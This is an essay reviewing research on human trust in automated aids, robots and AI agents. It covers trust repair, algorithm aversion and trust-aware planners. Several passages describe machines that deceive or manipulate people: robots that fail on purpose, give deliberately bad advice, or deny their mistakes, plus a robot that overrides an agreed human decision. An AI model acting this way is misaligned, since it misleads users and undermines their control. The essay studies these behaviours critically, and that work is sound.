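The solution is to keep gathering evidence about the agent at low risk. The developer could give it a copy of the database to work on, or jobs whose results she can discard. This takes some of her time, but far less than doing every job by hand because of one deletion.

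### When the automation gets better

People may not regain trust in a machine even if they keep using it as it improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people judge, over 300 trials, which of two colours dominated an image, with recommendations from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, and trust declined as expected. For another, reliability rose from 50% to 100%, but trust still declined. Trust increased in a further group, for whom reliability started at 70% and rose to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after people encounter low reliability, and that people should start using automation only when it is good enough.

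A running count of successes and failures can partly explain this result. Suppose a user starts with an optimistic belief, equivalent to having seen 40 successes and 10 failures, and then counts each new failure twice while using an aid that improves by ten percentage points every 50 trials. Trust starts at 80%, falls to 49% after the first 100 trials, and recovers only to 62% by the end because the many early failures still count, even though the aid has just been right 50 times in a row. But trust does rise during the second half of this example, so a steady decline would need some other explanation.

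The simplest explanation is that participants couldn't tell that the aid was improving, because they couldn't tell which of its recommendations were right. *Most people dont trust automation*, a Dalhousie University post about the research, acknowledges that the experiment did not directly give users feedback on performance. The colours were also hard to tell apart by eye.

The same laboratory ran two follow-up experiments, and the decline did not recur in either. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people recruited online, who again received no feedback. They asked for an answer before and after each recommendation to count how often people switched to agree with the aid. Average trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse, but people tended to follow the aid more as it improved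 and less as it got worse. These two trends in following the aid differed clearly, though neither was significant by itself.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then told another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. People whose aid started out perfect and declined to chance accuracy trusted it more throughout than people whose aid started at chance, which suggests that first impressions last. This difference may be less certain than the statistics imply, because the analysis seems to treat each person's repeated measurements as if they came from different people.

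These flat ratings are hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results, in which trust changed after every trial and ended up close to the aid's reliability. In their experiment each aid's reliability stayed the same, so participants had to learn it only once. Participants also rated their trust after every trial, right after seeing the result, while Holland and Neyedli asked every ten trials. People may be reasonably good at learning how reliable a machine is but poor at noticing when its reliability changes. If so, a developer who installs a much better version of her agent should tell colleagues that it is new, because they may not notice the improvement from using it.

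### Avoiding algorithms after seeing them err

Low trust is easier to call disproportionate when it makes people choose a worse option. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants would do at a business school. Participants also chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was better on average, but people who had seen it forecast and err were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

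The errors alone can't easily justify choosing the human over the model, because the human made more or larger ones. Participants seem to have judged the model more harshly for its errors. This may be because they expected a machine to be nearly perfect and were surprised by any error, while they expected people to make mistakes and perhaps learn from them.

Later experiments showed limits to this result. In 2018 the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail beforehand, so this finding is compatible with the earlier result. People may start out well disposed to algorithms and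 turn against them after an error.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested whether people forgive machines less readily than humans. In a simulated X-ray task, they presented the same kind of support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then made errors, then became perfect again. Trust fell and recovered in all three groups, and people were about as forgiving of the AI as of the humans. They trusted the expert most and the novice least. Aversion to algorithms after an error therefore seems to depend on the task and the available alternative, rather than being a fixed feature of how people treat machines.

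### Apologies, explanations and promises

A machine can also respond to its own failure. The developer's agent might apologise for deleting the folder, explain that it mistook the folder for temporary files, or promise to ask before deleting anything again. Researchers took these strategies from studies of how people repair trust with each other.

Studies of trust repair have produced inconsistent results. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) calls the existing approach "atheoretical" and unsustainable, and says a coherent model of how repair works is urgently needed. Without one, it is hard to know why an apology helps in one experiment and not in another. The experiments may have involved different machines and different failures, and measured trust at different times. A rating taken seconds after an apology may reflect politeness or relief, while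 one taken an hour later may mostly reflect what the machine did in the meantime.

Attempts to repair trust also seem to fall short when failures are repeated. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Denials did worst, and the other three ended up about equally effective. This would make sense if people learn to discount statements that the robot's behaviour keeps contradicting.

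### Giving up authority

A machine could back up its promise by giving up some of its power to act. *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Kroon, 2025), tested this with 30 people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Each person led a team with RescueBot, a robot that explored by itself, and HelperBot, a robot that followed instructions. The team agreed at the start that the human would decide what HelperBot did. After about four minutes, RescueBot broke this agreement by ordering HelperBot to assist it without asking the human.

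RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also became less autonomous. It recommended actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let these participants stop it from asking HelperBot for help.

| Average trust | Before the violation | After the violation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

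Neither strategy restored trust. After the repair attempt, trust fell a further 1.4 points in the group given the promise alone and 5.9 points in the group with reduced authority. The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, was not significant. With 15 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that reduced authority could have done anywhere from 13 points worse to 4 points better than the promise alone.

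The experiment was also a difficult test for any repair strategy. In the second group the violation had lowered trust by only about two points, so there was little to repair. One participant in the other group seems not to have noticed any violation, and wrote that the robots "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". The simulation slowed down badly towards the end of the mission, and participants complained that the robots were slow or had gone silent, which may have lowered trust whatever RescueBot said. Kroon had no group without a repair attempt, so the promise may have prevented a larger fall or done nothing.

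Reducing a robot's authority has a drawback, because someone else has to make the decisions. Participants were already managing a map, a chat window and two robots, and they had more choices to make when RescueBot was less autonomous. Kroon suggests that the button may also have kept reminding people of the violation. Nine of the 15 people with the button used it to block RescueBot, but five of those nine had restored its permission by the end. They may have forgiven it, or found that the team worked better when the two robots cooperated.

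### Restoring trust that the machine has not earned

The main objection to trust repair is that an apology does not make a machine more reliable. If the developer's agent is careless, she is right to trust it less, and a message that raises her trust again will encourage misuse. In the break-even example, an apology that persuaded her to stop checking would save her almost two hours over 100 jobs if the agent were 99% reliable, but waste more than four hours if it were 90% reliable.

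Most measures of trust repair cannot detect the harm of raising trust above what the machine's reliability warrants. Kroon defined trust recovery as trust at the end minus trust just after the violation, so a convincing lie would count as a success. A better test would vary the machine's reliability after the failure and measure whether the repair brings trust closer to that level. An apology would fail this test if it raised trust equally in reliable and unreliable machines.

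Some kinds of repair give people a reason to change their minds. If the agent's explanation is true, and its makers have since corrected how it recognises temporary files, the deletion is poor evidence of its future behaviour. Even without a correction, the developer can learn from a true explanation which folders are at risk and watch them. But a plausible, false explanation may reassure her just as much, so she needs some way to check it. A promise is useful only if something makes the agent keep it, and an agent that retains no memory between sessions may break its promise in the next one.

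Reducing an agent's authority can help even if trust never recovers, because it limits the harm a failure can do. If the agent can no longer delete files, for example, an uncaught failure might waste 5 minutes instead of 50. With the other numbers in the break-even example unchanged, the developer can then stop checking the agent even if she believes it is only 70% reliable.

Trying to repair trust can also be justified when trust has fallen too far. An operator who gives one failure far too much weight and goes back to doing the work by hand will never see the successes that would correct the mistake. An apology or explanation that persuades the operator to try the machine again, under supervision, allows them to judge it by its performance. It is much harder to justify persuading them to leave the machine unchecked.

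## Designing a machine's behaviour around human trust

A machine could plan its work around its user's trust from the start, rather than only apologising or making promises after a failure. The developer's coding agent might begin with jobs that are easy to undo, and touch the database only after she had seen a few of them go well. Researchers have built planners that choose such an order automatically. The researchers want people to let a capable machine work but stop one that is about to fail.

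### A planner that estimates trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object by hand. In one of the paper's studies, people who were new to the robot stopped it from taking the glass, although it could handle every object safely.

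The team scores points for each object:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner is a trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects are still on the table but not how much the person trusts it. The model therefore treats trust as a hidden level from 1 to 7, and the planner keeps a probability for each level.

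After each move, the model updates trust with a simple equation:

*new trust = m × (old trust) + k + random variation*

The numbers *m* and *k* depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle, a failure with the glass or an intervention at the can.

Another part of the model predicts interventions. The more people trust the robot, the more likely they think it is to succeed with a given object. If *q* is that likelihood, the average score they expect from letting the robot continue is

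*v = q × (points for success) + (1 − q) × (points for failure)*

and the chance that they let it continue is *1 / (1 + e^(−v))*. For three values of *q*, the formula gives these chances:

| Person's estimate that the robot will succeed | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

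Someone who gives the robot an even chance will nearly always stop it from taking the glass, but will often let it take a bottle. (Taken literally, the formula also has people stop the robot at a bottle 27% of the time when they are certain it will succeed, which seems too often.)

The planner uses the same model in reverse to infer trust from what people do. Suppose it starts with even odds that the person puts the robot's chance of success at 50% or at 90%. If the person lets the robot take a bottle, the probability that they are the more trusting kind rises only to 53%, because a wary person would often allow that too. If they let it take the glass, the probability rises to 95%.

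The planner then looks for the actions with the highest average score over the whole task. If the robot never fails, reaching for the glass earns an average of 0.14 points with a person who thinks it has a 50% chance of succeeding, and 2.57 with one who thinks it has a 90% chance. Taking the bottles first is therefore worthwhile if a few successes make the person much more confident.

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, decided whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. When people intervened, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. The model predicted interventions only a little better than a version that ignored trust, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4. The model with trust also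 had more parameters, so it would probably have fitted slightly better even if trust made no difference.

### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues then compared the planner with one that ignored trust. The robot that ignored trust went for the most valuable object first, starting with the glass, followed by the can and the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. This robot did not see people's trust ratings, so it estimated trust from the model. In both conditions the robot succeeded whenever people let it try.

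| | Online, with videos | In person, with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 201 | 20 |
| Reduction in interventions at the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions at the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Advantage in total score, in standard deviations | about 0.4 | about 1.5 |

Teams working with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. The estimate from the real-robot experiment is much less precise because each group had only ten people.

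People intervened less with the trust-POMDP robot, but average trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success raises trust more than a late one, so the other robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it take the glass at the start. The trust-POMDP robot seems to have done better because it took its risks later, when people were more willing to allow them, rather than because people trusted it more overall.

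The experiments don't show that a robot needs to estimate trust to get this benefit. A robot with a fixed rule to take the safest objects first would also have started with the bottles, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Estimating trust should help more when people differ a lot and the right order depends on the person.

### Failing on purpose

Because the robot in those experiments never failed, every intervention lost the team points. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try loses the team an average of 7.8 points, so the team does better if the person steps in. The planner therefore has the robot reach for the glass first, when trust is lowest and the person is most likely to stop it.

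The researchers then let the simulated robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The planner had the robot reach for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the person stopped it, trust was already low and the robot did not need to lower it further. If the person let it continue, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose before it reached for the glass, by which point the person was likely to step in.

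The robot gives up at most 0.9 points by deliberately dropping all three bottles, but loses 7.8 points each time it attempts the glass. Dropping the bottles is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to stop the robot at the glass. If bottles were still worth a point each, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a planner designed to maximise trust. Maximising trust therefore did not maximise performance. A planner that optimises only trust takes a broken glass into account only insofar as it affects the person's trust.

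The difference is statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.06 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues did not report the planner's score in the same conditions without deliberate failures, so the simulation doesn't show how much dropping the bottles helped. They did not test deliberate failure with people.

### Whether this deceives people

When a robot drops a bottle it could have carried, the person wrongly learns that it can't carry bottles. A dropped plastic bottle does no harm, and the person may end up with a more accurate view of the risk to the glass, but they still have a false belief about the robot's abilities. The model can't represent this mistake because it uses a single level of trust for everything the robot does, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

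The method may also stop working once people know about it. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who learned that it sometimes fails on purpose could no longer tell whether a failure was deliberate, and might question its successes too. Others, unaware of this, might switch off the robot after it dropped three bottles in a row.

The robot also had few honest alternatives, because it could not speak and, in the model, had to reach for every object on the table. A robot that could show a warning light beside the glass would seldom need to drop bottles.

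A planner can manipulate people in other ways if its designers reward it only for task performance. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They assumed that people who distrust the robot tend to do the opposite of what it recommends. At a trust level of 0.2, for instance, the person does the opposite 80% of the time. If a distrusted robot detects a likely threat, it can therefore protect the person better by advising against the gear. This bad advice lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite next time.

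Guo and colleagues warn that such behaviour could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. They added a reward for gaining trust that was large early in the mission and shrank later. In simulation, this helped the robot establish trust without much loss of performance. But the simulation included no real people, and few users are likely to be as consistently contrary as the simulated ones.

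Maximising trust can also lead to deception. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, used data from 16 people to model how trust changes when a hospital robot fails to deliver medicine. A person with high trust had an 88% chance of keeping it if the robot denied making a mistake, compared with 67% if it apologised and promised to do better. A planner designed only to preserve trust would therefore have the robot deny every mistake. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

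Preserving trust would not have helped these participants' scores. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, while a manual delivery always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so relying on it earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery. It would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual delivery.

### Showing what a robot can't do

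A robot can lower excessive trust honestly by showing its limits. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, designed a planner that estimates how capable the person believes the robot is with each kind of item, instead of estimating a single level of trust. The planner receives a reward when that belief is close to the truth. For example, if a person thinks the robot succeeds 90% of the time but it succeeds 20% of the time, the match between belief and truth is 0.3 out of 1.

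One test used a shopping task in which a person and a robot filled a bag from a list that only the person could see. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and the person could not pick up bottles of corrosive cleaner. To signal that it could not lift the sweets, the robot could hover its arm above them instead of dropping them.

Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people and excluded four after a consistency check. Participants who worked with the new planner scored higher in the last three of five rounds than those with a standard one, and reported more trust in the robot at the end. Their beliefs about what the robot could do also became more accurate over the rounds. The experiment shows that a robot can reveal its weaknesses and still end up more trusted, but it does not isolate the effect of hovering, because the new planner also differed from the standard one in other ways, such as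 learning what the person could do.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that designers aim for trust that is good enough for the task, which they call "satisficing". They focus mainly on dangerous work such as search and rescue, where the amount of trust a team needs can change from minute to minute. A crew might leave a slow rover to map an empty building, but would need far more trust to let a drone fly itself near civilians. A team can therefore have too little trust even if the robot has made no errors.

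In their plan, the crew learns before the mission how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agrees when control should pass between people and robots. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people delegate tasks, how closely they monitor the robots and how often they override them. It compares the estimate with the trust that the task requires. If there is a mismatch, the team has three options:

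- Raise trust, for example through an explanation or a run of successful tasks.
- Lower trust that is too high, for example by warning that the next task may be beyond the robot.
- Lower the trust required, by giving people more control.

The last of these is variable autonomy. If a firefighter steers the drone past the civilians herself, she no longer needs to trust its steering. The idea has a long history. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) notes that Muir advised designers to let users decide which functions to automate.

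Variable autonomy doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the machine, so it avoids the problem of deception. Webb and Hunt also think people should make some decisions however good the robot is, such as whether to abandon a search to help evacuate a civilian. But control may pass to people when they are busiest. The rescue operators in Brisbane dealt with the robots' finds more slowly when they could also steer the robots.

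Most of the proposal is still an outline. Webb, Hunt and their colleagues have tested one possible measure of trust in an experiment with 22 people, each of whom worked with two rovers in a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements synchronised with those of the rover they used most. However, the researchers deliberately interrupted communications in one condition, and it is hard to move in step with a robot that doesn't respond, regardless of how much you trust it. They also surveyed trust only before and after the mission, so the result doesn't show that synchrony could reveal a fall in trust during the mission.

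Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could try to repair trust when people override it more often or monitor it more closely, but these signs are also hard to interpret. The studies of Claude Code users and swerving cars suggest that people may intervene more without having lost trust, or stop monitoring before they have regained it.

In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote a minimum level of trust into a planner's instructions. A simulated self-driving car had to visit three junctions in order without the driver's trust falling below 2 out of 7. It also had to finish with at least an even chance that trust was 6 or higher. The planner could choose roads where the driver would see the car deal with a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck.

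Each of the 21 participants took both trust-aware routes and routes chosen only for distance. The trust-aware routes met the requirements 85% of the time and the shortest routes 77.5%. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest. The instructions put no value on journey time, so the car could take a detour solely to raise the driver's trust. Yu and colleagues also observed that drivers whose trust stayed low for a long time had difficulty regaining it, which is a reason to act before trust reaches the minimum.

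### Showing people how they compare with the machine

People also need to know whether the machine is better than they are, and a planner that estimates their trust doesn't provide this information. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions. Explaining why it might err increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

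Feedback on relative performance seems to have worked better. According to Abbass and colleagues, disuse disappeared when people received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own, even if they did not see its individual answers. This feedback has an advantage over an explanation because it favours the aid only when the aid performs better.

Telling people once, at the end of a task, that an aid outperformed them may not be enough to make them rely on it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments in which students saw about 200 pictures for three-quarters of a second each and gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Afterwards, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. All the students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten random pictures, at 50 cents per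 correct answer. Even among those who knew that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

Choosing themselves over the aid may have cost the students very little money. If a student was wrong on 20% of pictures and the aid on 10%, choosing the aid would have earned the student only 50 cents more on average. But money was not the only consideration, since 23% of participants in one of the experiments said they chose as they did because they trusted the aid less than themselves.

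The order in which people see the answers also matters. When the aid gave its answer first in another experiment, misuse became the bigger problem. Participants were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right.

Designers can provide this feedback only if they know the right answers. In the soldier task, the researchers knew which pictures contained a soldier. The developer has no such answers for database moves, and she may have done too few by hand to know her own error rate. Her team could still compare people and agents on old jobs whose results it has already checked.

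### What a design team would specify and measure

A design team would first specify what the machine may do without approval, which events hand control to a person, and how the machine gets its authority back. It could also rule out deliberate failures and false denials, so that no planner can choose them. Then it would measure how people work with the machine:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
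|---|---|---|
| Checking time | Minutes spent checking, including the time needed to return to other work | It is zero if people have given up on the machine |
| Needless interventions | Share of correct jobs that people stop, change or redo | It is low if nobody is looking |
| Missed failures | Share of known faults that people let through | It is low if people stop almost everything |
| Recovery time | Time after a failure until checking returns to the level that the machine's reliability justifies | It can look good if people relax while the fault is still there |

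The team can count missed failures only if it knows where the faults are, so it would plant some. Suppose people work through 200 jobs, 20 of them with a planted fault. They catch 15 of the faults, missing 25%, and needlessly intervene in 18 of the 180 correct jobs, or 10%. At these rates, and with the same costs as in the break-even example, checking is worthwhile when the machine is less than about 94.8% reliable.

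Tests of recovery time, like tests of trust repair, need to vary the machine's reliability after the failure. People should gradually check the machine less if it then works properly, and keep checking it often if it continues to fail.

Planted faults are a form of deception too, so the team should tell people beforehand that the test includes some. The warning will probably make them more alert than usual, and they will see faults more often than they would at work. They are therefore likely to miss a smaller share of failures in the test than on the job.
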